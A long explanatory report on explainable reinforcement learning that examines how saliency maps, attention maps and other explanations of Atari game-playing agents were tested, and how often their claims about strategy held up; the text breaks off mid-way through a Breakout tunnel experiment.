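# How often explanations of game-playing agents failed later tests

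## What an explanation of a game-playing agent claims, and how it can fail

A game-playing agent is a program that picks actions in a game. Researchers most often try to explain agents that are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network plays the game and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that its actions bring in more reward over time. The resulting rules of play are stored only in these weights, often millions of numbers, so the people who built a winning agent may not know how it wins.

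Research that tries to close this gap is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole way of playing, a particular stretch of play, or a single choice of action. Much of the work uses Atari 2600 games, which a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment made the field's standard test bed. The explanation may be a coloured picture, a sentence or a diagram of the network's parts. Whatever its form, it amounts to a claim that *this* part is responsible for *that* behaviour, as *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) puts it. Such a claim can be wrong in several ways, and a single frame of Pong can show the main ones.

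### One frame of Pong

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. In the Atari version, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the game's own code moves the opponent's paddle on the left. In an example frame, the ball is halfway across the screen, travelling right and rising. The agent's paddle is too low to meet it, and the opponent's paddle is at about the height of the ball.

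A typical agent receives the last four frames in grayscale, which lets it detect motion as well as position. This input contains only brightness values, with no labels for the ball or paddle. The network's layers turn these values into a score for each action (up, down, or stay put).

What the scores mean depends on the design of the agent, and four terms cover most cases. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, either one fixed action per situation or a probability for each. The *value* of a situation is the reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. A *Q-value* is the same expectation for one particular action: what will come in if the agent goes up now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two. In the notation of Wang, Schaul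 and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with *s* for the situation and *a* for the action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose that in the frozen frame, going up has a Q-value of 0.8, staying put 0.4, and going down 0. The policy picks "up" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the value of the frame is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. An action's advantage is how much better it is than this average, which gives +0.3 for up, −0.1 for staying put, and −0.5 for down.

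The distinction matters when explaining the scores. The deep Q-network (DQN), the design that made Atari a standard test, outputs Q-values. Each is the sum of value and advantage, so a change on the screen can raise every action's score without changing which action the agent chooses. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a region can matter to such a network because it bears on how well the game is going or on what to do next. Wang and colleagues built a network that estimates value and advantage separately, and drew a heat map for each on the racing game Enduro. In one frame with no car close ahead, the value map marked the score display and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, while the advantage map marked very little. With a car immediately in front, the advantage map lit up too. Actor-critic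 agents also have separate outputs, one for the policy (the actor) and another for the value (the critic).

### What the tools measure

A *saliency map* is a heat map over the screen that shows how strongly each region affects the network's output. It is often made by blurring a small patch of the frame, running the network again, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this across the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the ball in Pong. Blurring the ball gives the policy less information about where it is, and if the output then changes a lot, the ball appears bright on the map. Other maps use calculus to measure how steeply the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Both kinds are forms of *feature attribution*, which divides an output among the inputs or internal features that contributed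 to it.

An *attention map* looks similar, but it is made without disturbing the input. Some networks contain an attention layer, which gives each part of the input a weight before passing it on, and the map shows those weights. A region with a large weight can still have little effect on the action, because later layers can discard the information from that region.

The other two tools work on the network's internals. A *probe* is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict a concept, such as the height of the ball, from the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce during play). If the probe does well on frames it was not trained on, the activations contain enough information to estimate the ball's height, but the network may not use that information to steer the paddle. An *internal intervention* tests whether it does. The researcher replaces the activation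 pattern for a high ball with the pattern for a low one and checks whether the paddle moves down. This test provides the most direct evidence available for a *mechanistic claim*, a claim about which internal parts compute what, and how, provided that the edit changed only what the researcher meant to change.

### Location, representation, strategy

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed the published claims based on saliency maps and proposed a standard form for them: a concept is salient, *therefore* the agent has learned a certain representation, *which results in* a certain behaviour. This form contains three claims that differ greatly in scope.

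A *location claim* is that a given region or object affects the agent's output, for example that the ball and both paddles in the Pong frame affect the scores. A *representation claim* is that the network encodes a given concept, such as the height of the ball. A *strategy claim* is that the agent acts for a stated reason, such as to send the ball past its opponent. A saliency map measures only location, so any claim about representation or strategy comes from the person looking at the map. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually make maps for one trained agent on a few moments of play and then interpret its strategy by eye.

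Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that often won with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps, where the agent's own paddle was bright just before the shot and the ball was not. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploits the game's predictability. That may be right, but the network had a memory of earlier frames and only the current frame was blurred, so the ball could also have been dark because the agent had already predicted its path.

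Seven years later, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used their own Pong agents to run a test that can settle this kind of question. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they found that maps of the agents marked the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents watched the ball and aimed past the opponent. They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. An agent that watched the opponent only to aim should then aim badly but still return the ball. These agents could not return the ball at all, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

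This happens because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 99.6% between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. An agent can therefore read the ball's height off the opponent's paddle, which would explain why it goes up on the frozen frame. The map's location claim was true, since the opponent's paddle does affect the output, but the strategy claim that people would naturally infer from it was false. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, write that such a map "lures" viewers into thinking that the agent attends to everything relevant. A probe could mislead in the same way. If trained to read the ball's height, it might succeed by reading the height of the opponent's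 paddle instead, because the two are nearly the same in ordinary play.

Reliance on the opponent's paddle as a guide is by far the best available explanation for why the networks' scores collapsed when the opponent was missing from the Pong screen. The networks never saw such a screen in training, so its unfamiliarity could have caused the collapse instead, but two other pieces of evidence make that less likely. Delfosse and colleagues also trained decision trees over named objects, whose rules a person can read, and the tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested something similar about a home-made version of Pong, where agents trained against an opponent that tracked the ball perfectly seemed to use its paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. Both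 pieces of evidence are indirect, because neither involves examining how the pixel-reading networks work internally.

### Four verdicts

This report uses four labels for claims like these. A claim is *upheld* if someone ran a test that could have gone against it and the result agreed with it. It is *narrowed* if it holds only in a weaker form or in fewer situations than its wording covers. For example, the claim "The agent can put its paddle where the ball will arrive" holds for Delfosse and colleagues' agents only while the opponent is visible. A claim is *contradicted* if the test gave a result that the claim rules out, as happened with the claim that the agent watches the ball and looks at the opponent only to aim.

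Every other claim is *untested*, which does not mean false. Atrey and colleagues list four claims that Greydanus and colleagues made about Pong, including the kill-shot reading, and record no experiment for any of them. The invisible-paddle result doesn't test these claims either, because it concerns different networks, and two networks can learn the same game in different ways. The label also covers claims that can't be tested. One claim in the same list, about the submarine game Seaquest, is that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone might show that to be false, which is hard to answer until somebody specifies what misunderstanding would look like in play.

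### A bad instrument and a bad reading

The method that produces a map can fail separately from the claims people base on the map, and researchers test it without relying on any claim about a particular agent. A *sanity check* replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. A test of *fidelity*, also called faithfulness, checks how well the explanation matches what drives the output, for example by blanking out the regions that the map ranks highest and measuring the effect. Huber and colleagues ran both kinds of test on five map-making methods, using four Atari games.

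Maier and colleagues provide an unusually clear example of a method failing, because the right answer is known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients, which many saliency maps are based on, can be computed through it. They then measured how much the joystick affects the picture in Space Invaders. The plain gradient was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the cannon. This happened because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through that step.

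When a method fails like this, the claims that rest on it go back to being untested, but they aren't shown to be false. A map that ignored the learned weights and simply traced edges would still highlight the Pong ball, and the ball might still matter to the agent. In the invisible-paddle case, the map was right about which objects mattered, but the interpretation of it was wrong. Counting both kinds of failure together would overstate how often researchers' claims have turned out false, and it would hide the fact that a better map would not have corrected the Pong explanation.

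### Why games suit an audit

Explanations of game-playing agents are easy to test because a researcher can change the game itself, let the same agent play on, and compare its behavior with and without the change. Atrey and colleagues explain that this is better than changing the picture, because a blurred patch gives the network an image that the game would never draw, and nobody knows how the network should respond to it. If the researcher instead moves the ball in the game's internal state, the game draws the new frame in its usual way. For their own experiments, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable parts.

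The original games are harder to alter because their source code is not public, but a program that runs them can read and change their memory. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to change a game by overwriting memory cells during play; in Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. The console has only 128 bytes of such memory. The emulator can also replay the same game from the same starting point and joystick inputs, so a researcher can run it with and without the change and attribute any difference to the change.

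An edit to the game can unintentionally alter other things that matter, as teleporting the player to a new position might. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for such edits. A drop in score may also mean only that the new version is harder, so Blüml and colleagues mostly choose changes that should make the game no harder for people. If people still play well after the change and the agent does not, added difficulty is a poor explanation for the agent's lower score.

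Editing the game most directly tests claims about an agent's strategy. It is a less direct test of claims about a network's internal parts, where, as Maier and colleagues stress, nobody has an independent account of the true mechanism to check against. The console they studied is fully known, but they did not study a learned agent, and knowing how a console works does not explain the network that plays on it. Still, a claim about an agent's reasons usually implies something about what the agent will do when the game changes, and researchers have been able to test that since they began publishing such claims around 2015. This report asks how many of those claims anyone tested, and how many of the tested claims held.

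## What heat maps of Atari agents were said to show, 2015 to 2019

Heat maps of Atari agents date from 2015. By 2019 researchers had four main ways to make them, based on gradients, blurring, masking whole objects, and attention layers built into the agent. Papers from these years usually say that an agent "attends to" the bright areas, although each method measures something different and none measures what the agent is trying to do.

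### Maps made by changing the picture

The gradient maps came from work on image classifiers. The brightness of pixel *i* on the value map that Wang and colleagues drew is the size of the slope

|∂V(s) / ∂sᵢ|,

and the advantage map uses A(s, a) in place of V(s), with *a* the action that the network rates highest. The full set of these slopes is a Jacobian, so researchers often call the pictures Jacobian maps. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, applied the idea to ordinary DQN agents, alongside charts that place similar internal states of the network close together.

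A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. It would predict quite well what happens if the Pong ball fades by one shade of grey, but it can be a poor guide to what happens if the ball vanishes. Greydanus and colleagues also thought the resulting heat maps were generally poor. They pointed out that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image that doesn't look like the game.

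Their own method, blurring one small patch at a time, makes a change that a person could see. The saliency of the point (i, j) is half the squared change in the action scores:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².

Here *I* is the original frame, *I′* is the frame blurred around (i, j), and *u* is the list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down in Pong are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.4 and 0.7. The saliency of the ball is then ½ × (1.0² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.6. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction, and made a second map in the same way from the change in the value estimate.

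Squaring removes the sign, so the map shows that the ball mattered but not whether blurring it made "up" more or less likely. Saliency can also be high when a blur doesn't change how the agent plays. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so if a blur raised all three scores by 1, the agent would play exactly as before, but the saliency would be 1.5, more than twice that of the ball. The formula uses the raw scores because these gave sharper maps.

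Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with whole objects instead. Their program finds the objects in Ms. Pac-Man by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. It then paints over one object in the background colour and records

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a),

where *s′* is the frame without the object and *a* is the action that the agent chose. This keeps the sign. If *w* is positive, the object is "good", because removing it lowers the expected reward, and if *w* is negative, the object is "bad". A frame with one pellet fewer is also a frame that the game could really produce, unlike a frame with a smudge in it. On the other hand, the map can only show objects for which somebody has stored a picture. And because it uses a single Q-value, a ghost can look decisive when removing it would raise the score of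 every action equally.

### Attention built into the agent

All of these methods examine a trained agent. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) call this post-hoc saliency and contrast it with built-in saliency, where designers add a part to the network that produces a map during play. Built-in saliency became popular, and 15 of the 32 works on saliency maps that Saulières lists use attention.

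Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent that receives the screen only through an attention layer. A vision network first turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds a "key", a list of numbers for searching, and some "content", a list of numbers to pass on. A second network, which has a memory and chooses the actions, sends out four queries at each step. The attention layer compares each query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1 across the screen. It then computes

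answer = Σ (weight of cell × content of cell),

and passes only this sum, along with the queries and the previous action and reward, to the network that acts.

This design makes a dark region much more informative than one on an ordinary attention map, because a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the answer. Bright cells are harder to interpret because the vision network has its own memory and mixes information between neighbouring cells. A bright cell could therefore carry information about a ball that is, or was, somewhere else.

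Nikulin and colleagues made a smaller change, adding a module that scales each region's features up or down before the later layers of a standard network use them. Across six games, the new agents scored about as well as the originals or better, for example 624 against 618 in Breakout and 5,421 against 4,874 in Ms. Pac-Man. A second version produced sharper heat maps but played worse.

### From bright regions to strategies

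As early as 2015, Wang and colleagues wrote in the caption to their Enduro maps that the advantage part of the network pays attention to nearby cars "so as to avoid collisions". The maps show only where the network attends, and Wang and colleagues added the purpose themselves. It is plausible, but their paper was about a better network design, and they included the maps to illustrate it.

The best-known claims come from Greydanus and colleagues. They trained agents to play Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until the agents scored far higher than humans. They then made heat map videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted what stood out.

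In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues saw that the agent's own paddle was bright and the ball dark before the kill shot, and concluded that the agent was fragile and had "overfit to the particular opponent". That the agent relies on its own paddle at this point is a location claim. The overfitting claim is a strategy claim, and it implies that the agent would do worse against an opponent that moves differently. Maps of ordinary play can't test that prediction. Greydanus and colleagues did not change the opponent, although other researchers later did so with other Pong agents.

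One of their side experiments fits the other explanation for the dark ball, that the agent was following it from memory. They shrank the values in the network's memory by 1% at different moments, and this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

After watching the Space Invaders agent play, the researchers were unsure whether it picked out individual aliens or sprayed shots at dense clusters. On the maps, a particular alien lit up for the actor and then for the critic, and the agent shot it. The researchers concluded that the agent "had learned a sophisticated aiming strategy" in which it tracks a target. Another obvious explanation is that an alien may start to affect the scores once it happens to be in the line of fire, without the agent having selected it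 beforehand. One could test this by moving the highlighted alien shortly before the shot and seeing whether the ship follows.

In Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be bright on the heat map from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall started dark, lit up within 20 frames, and stayed bright for another 70. They concluded that the agent has a "tunneling mode", which it can switch on or off from one frame to the next. A mode is a state inside the network, so this is a representation claim, plus a strategy claim that depends on it.

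However, the bright patch was on the critic's map, and the critic does not choose actions. Its estimate of future reward should rise when the ball is about to get behind the wall, whether or not the agent steered it there. The critic's map is still relevant because the actor and the critic share most of the network, but the patch could look the same whether the agent aimed for a tunnel or reached one by chance.

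Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to diagnose agents that played badly. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to use the emptied corridors as a stand-in for Pac-Man's position, and the maps did not highlight the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty, which anyone can check without the map. In Enduro the map highlighted the distant mountains, "presumably as a navigation anchor", which they acknowledged was a guess about purpose.

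Mott and colleagues described strategies that recurred across many games. In Space Invaders, two bright spots move with the ship, one on each side, and the agent dodges when a bullet crosses one. They called such spots "trip-wires". In Breakout, the bright area first spreads around the ball, then narrows to a point on its path, and the paddle moves once the ball gets there. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the bright area runs along the corridors ahead of the player, which they interpreted as the agent scanning possible routes for enemies.

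These are also claims about strategy. The word "trip-wire" implies that the crossing triggers the dodge, but an agent that continuously tracked every bullet near the ship could produce much the same pictures. The scanning claim looks weaker given their own follow-up, which also made blur-based maps of the Ms. Pac-Man agent. In their example, the policy depended mostly on the area directly around Pac-Man, while the far corridors affected the value estimate. The long scan may therefore have more to do with estimating how well the game is going than with choosing a route.

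### The evidence offered at the time

The best evidence for the blur method was an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame and trained new agents to copy an expert agent. For one group, the hints encoded the expert's most likely move, so the agents could succeed by reading the hints. A control group received random hints and had to use the rest of the screen. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and nobody could distinguish the groups by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

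This was a real test, because the maps could have failed to highlight the hints. It supports the location claim that the method can find a region an agent relies on, at least when that region is small, fixed, and separate from the rest of the game. No similar experiment tested the strategy claims. Greydanus and colleagues knew where the hints were because they had put them there, but they had no independent knowledge of whether the Space Invaders agent aims or the Breakout agent has a tunneling mode. To validate those claims the same way, they would have needed to use agents with known strategies and check that people could identify those strategies from the maps.

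They went on to survey 31 students, who watched two Breakout agents, one trained with useful hints and the other with random ones. The students saw the videos first without maps and then with them. Each time, they answered which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
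| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but the students' comments suggest that the maps caused most of the improvement. Many said they had changed their minds because the first agent mainly watched "the green dots". The question used the word "robust", but a student could answer it by noticing this suspicious location, without understanding how either agent played Breakout.

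Mott and colleagues tested their attention maps in two ways. First, they set all attention weights below a tenth of the maximum to zero and let the agent keep playing. Its scores held up in the four games they tried, which directly confirmed the claim that the agent was getting its information mainly from the bright regions. Second, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, where and when none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again.

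The fish makes it unlikely that the agent was replaying memorised moves, at least in that episode. Neither test addresses the trip-wires. One could test those by suppressing the attention weights at those spots alone and seeing whether the agent stops dodging. Mott and colleagues were fairly careful on this point, and wrote that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

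### Whether maps help people predict an agent

If heat maps revealed an agent's strategy, people who saw them should be better at predicting its actions. Three user studies tested this or something close to it, and the results were mostly disappointing.

Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before a crucial move. Half then saw screenshots of the last moments, and half saw object maps of the same moments. The map group predicted the move correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. In an easier task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a given clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

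Results varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. So maps can help people correct a natural but wrong guess about an agent's goal, but nobody could predict when they would.

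Two of Greydanus's co-authors, Jonathan Dodge and Alan Fern, helped run a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a simple strategy game and recruited 124 people without AI training. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, a second got saliency maps, a third got bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, and a fourth got both maps and bars. In the instructions, the researchers described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which could lead people to infer intentions.

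Participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so any benefit should have appeared as improvement over the session, but no group improved. At three decision points the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, apparently because some people tried to consider everything they had seen. At the end, Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to describe the agent's method and scored the answers. Seeing the reward bars significantly improved these scores (p = 0.012). Seeing the maps had a weaker effect that was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

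The largest study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), again used Pac-Man. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards: the standard ones, rewards for eating power pills only, and the standard ones plus a penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 online participants watched five short clips of each agent. Half saw clips chosen at random from ordinary play, and the other half saw clips an algorithm had selected to show varied moments in which the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. About half of the participants in each group saw the clips with saliency maps overlaid.

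In one task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to an agent's strategy. Without maps, they averaged 1.5 points with random clips and 2.5 with selected clips. Adding maps made almost no difference with selected clips (2.55), and the average with random clips was lower when maps were included (0.73). In another task, participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. With random clips, maps raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65%, an increase that fell just short of significance. With selected clips, the share was about 70% with or without maps.

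In their written descriptions of the agents, participants who saw heat maps more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Those who saw well-chosen clips more often identified what the agent was trying to get, such as power pills. This fits the distinction between claims about location and claims about strategy, since the maps showed people something about where the agent's information came from, while they learned its goals by watching what it did.

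A map can be faithful and still be hard to use, so none of these results shows that the maps were inaccurate. In the Pac-Man study, participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers. Participants with AI training seemed to benefit more from the maps when comparing agents, but there were too few of them to be sure. In a short version published in 2022, Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that agents are a harder case than image classifiers because the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted object affects a long-term policy. Seeing which object a classifier used may be enough to understand why it labelled a photo "dog". Because the results were discouraging, a follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with a breakdown of expected rewards.

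### Why a convincing map can be wrong

Researchers often judged maps by eye. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018), which trained agents for a shooting game, concluded from bright areas around the monster that the network had learned to pay attention to "reasonable regions". Iyer and colleagues decided "by visual inspection" that object maps were better than pixel maps. *Explain Your Move* (2019) also presented its more focused maps as easier for people to interpret, though it supported this with a human study on chess.

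This standard favours maps that agree with the viewer. People would look at the monster, so they trust a map that marks it, and then treat the map as evidence that the agent looks at the monster too. A map's fidelity depends only on whether it shows what drives the network. If a network responds to scattered pixels in the background, a faithful map should look messy. The speckled look of gradient maps therefore makes them hard to use, but it is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

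Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with eye-tracking data from people playing the same games, treating human gaze as "ground truth". The maps matched it much better than chance. This was more rigorous than judging the maps by eye, but it still tested whether they highlighted what a person would look at. An agent doesn't need to use the same parts of the screen as people do. A person playing Pong presumably watches the ball, while the agents in the invisible-paddle test depended heavily on the opponent's paddle. For those agents, a map that closely matched human gaze would have hidden that dependence.

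Nikulin and colleagues listed nine earlier papers on agents with built-in attention or similar maps in a table. For seven of them, the table gives only the game score, which measures how well the agent plays but doesn't test whether the map is right. The other two compared their maps with human gaze or a stand-in for it. The table somewhat understates how much testing researchers had done, because it leaves out checks like the one Mott and colleagues ran on weak attention weights. Still, researchers were making claims much faster than they were testing them. In late 2019, Atrey and colleagues collected 46 of these claims from 11 papers and began checking the evidence for each.

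## The first survey of these claims and the first experiments on them, 2019 to 2020

Atrey and colleagues, three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented their paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2020. Half of the paper surveys the claims researchers had drawn from heat maps and the evidence they gave. The other half reports experiments in which the three edited Atari games and checked whether the maps changed as the claim being tested implied. The survey's main finding holds up well. The experiments are harder to interpret, partly because some results in the text don't match the tables in the appendix.

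### Counting the claims

The survey covered 90 papers that cited one of the four main kinds of map. Eleven of them used maps as evidence about what an agent was doing, and these contained 46 claims. For each claim, Atrey and colleagues recorded whether it offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour and whether the researchers who made it had run a further experiment to check it.

| Type of map | Claims | Offered an explanation | Had a further experiment |
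|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Of the 46 claims, 87% explained behaviour and 7% were supported by an experiment. All of them relied on interpreting the bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on.

The appendix quotes every claim, and the count is correct. But three teams supplied two-thirds of the claims. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) supplied 17 in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, many of them descriptions of a single frame. Greydanus and colleagues supplied 8, and Mott and colleagues supplied 6.

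Some of the survey's labels are also debatable. The survey labels the famous claim that a Breakout agent has a "tunneling mode" as offering no explanation. It labels Mott and colleagues' general claim that their agent attends to the player and enemies as having no experiment, although they had pasted a fish into Seaquest and seen the agent's attention move to it.

Six of the 46 claims don't come from heat maps of an agent. Three of these describe a network that Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018) trained to pick out objects in game video. The other three are the only claims that researchers had followed up with experiments. So by the survey's count, researchers had run no further experiments on any claim that came from a heat map of an agent.

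### The three claims with an experiment

Annasamy and Sycara (2018) made two of these claims in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They built a version of DQN meant to be easier to study. For each action, the network stores 20 lists of numbers, called "keys", and pairs each key with a fixed Q-value between −25 and 25. The network turns the current screen into a list of the same length, compares it with every key, and gives the most similar keys the most weight. The action's Q-value is the weighted average of its keys' Q-values.

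Annasamy and Sycara also trained the system to redraw screens from these internal lists, so they could turn each key into a picture. The picture should show the kind of situation in which the agent expects, for example, a return of 25 from going right. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs in many places. This suggested that the agent had memorised Pac-Man's positions along its usual routes and was choosing moves by recognising them.

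If so, the agent should ignore anything new along its path. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and continued with its old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared the familiar triangular formation of aliens. When Annasamy and Sycara turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

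Either test could have gone the other way, so both claims count as upheld. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a few hand-made situations, with no count of how often the agent failed in them. Annasamy and Sycara also chose actions by comparing the current screen with the pictures of the keys, and measured how often the result agreed with the agent's own choice. The best agreement was about 31%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine actions. They wrote that 80% to 90% would have suggested memorisation, and thought that poor reconstructions might explain the gap. The tests therefore give decent evidence that the agent was inflexible, and weaker evidence that memorised positions were the reason.

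Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal made the third claim in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They call their approach "fundamentally different" from saliency maps, although the survey lists it under blurring. They trained an image generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play and searched for generated screens that pushed the agent's outputs to an extreme, such as the highest possible Q-value for going up.

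Rupprecht and colleagues tried this on Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When oxygen is very low, going up is the only sensible move, so an agent that had learned this should not rate the other moves highly. But the search produced low-oxygen screens for every action, and they concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they then watched it play several games, it died mainly from suffocation.

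Rupprecht and colleagues made this check by looking at how the agent died, though Atrey and colleagues describe it as collecting more saliency samples from further games. The deaths are better evidence because they don't depend on the same pictures as the claim. Rupprecht and colleagues give no figures for the check, and they admit that one could have found the flaw, more slowly, by going through the 10,000 frames directly.

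The same paper contains a more impressive test that the survey leaves out. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They then generated scenes in which the agent expected a poor outcome. None of the scenes showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise pedestrians as a danger. When they moved the agent to a version with pedestrians looking at their phones, it ran the pedestrians over.

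All three tested claims in the survey concern an agent's weaknesses, and in each case the team that made the claim also designed the test.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

For their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, instead of the image drawn from it. A claim like "the agent aims at tunnels" is about that state. Smudging the wall in Breakout changes some pixels but does not remove the tunnel from the game's state.

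They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels and leaves the game state alone. Blurring a patch is an example.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept that the claim is about. If a researcher mirrors the Breakout wall, it still has a tunnel.
- A *fat-hand* intervention also alters the concept by accident.

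The last two depend on how the concept is worded. For example, mirroring the wall keeps "there is a tunnel" true but makes "there is a tunnel on the left" false.

The test relies on a trained network's weights staying the same during play. Atrey and colleagues argue that if an area is bright because the network recognises a tunnel there, it should stay about as bright in any edited game that still contains the tunnel. They measure an object's brightness as the average over a small box around it.

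This reasoning has a gap, because brightness measures how much the output depends on an object at that moment, which can vary even if the network always recognises the object. A driver may recognise a red light from far away, but hiding the light wouldn't change how they drive until they got closer. A change in brightness is therefore good evidence against the claim that the map lights up for tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about what the network recognises, and it doesn't show whether the agent aims.

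Atrey and colleagues edited the games with Toybox, which Clary and Jensen had helped to build. A first version appeared in *ToyBox* (2018). *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) then presented rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that let a researcher pause a game, change its state and resume play. The copies can't be exact, so the team trained 30 agents per game, ten with each of three algorithms. The agents performed about as well as on the originals and ranked in roughly the same order, except on Space Invaders, where Toybox has only the first level and the scores were not comparable.

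For the case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained new agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a common actor-critic algorithm. They watched the agents play with the maps overlaid, picked out behaviour that seemed atypical, interesting or popular, and turned it into three hypotheses. They say their choice of model was arbitrary, because they were more interested in how to test explanations than in these particular explanations. Since the agents were new, the experiments did not retest any of the 46 claims on its original agent.

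### The Breakout tunnel

The first hypothesis is the closest to a published claim. In one Breakout frame, the gap in the bricks was bright on the blur-based saliency map. The hypothesis was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball toward the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, both on its own and together with the ball and paddle. Neither version reproduced the original pattern on the new tunnel. They then slid the bricks sideways by different amounts. The tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetrical.

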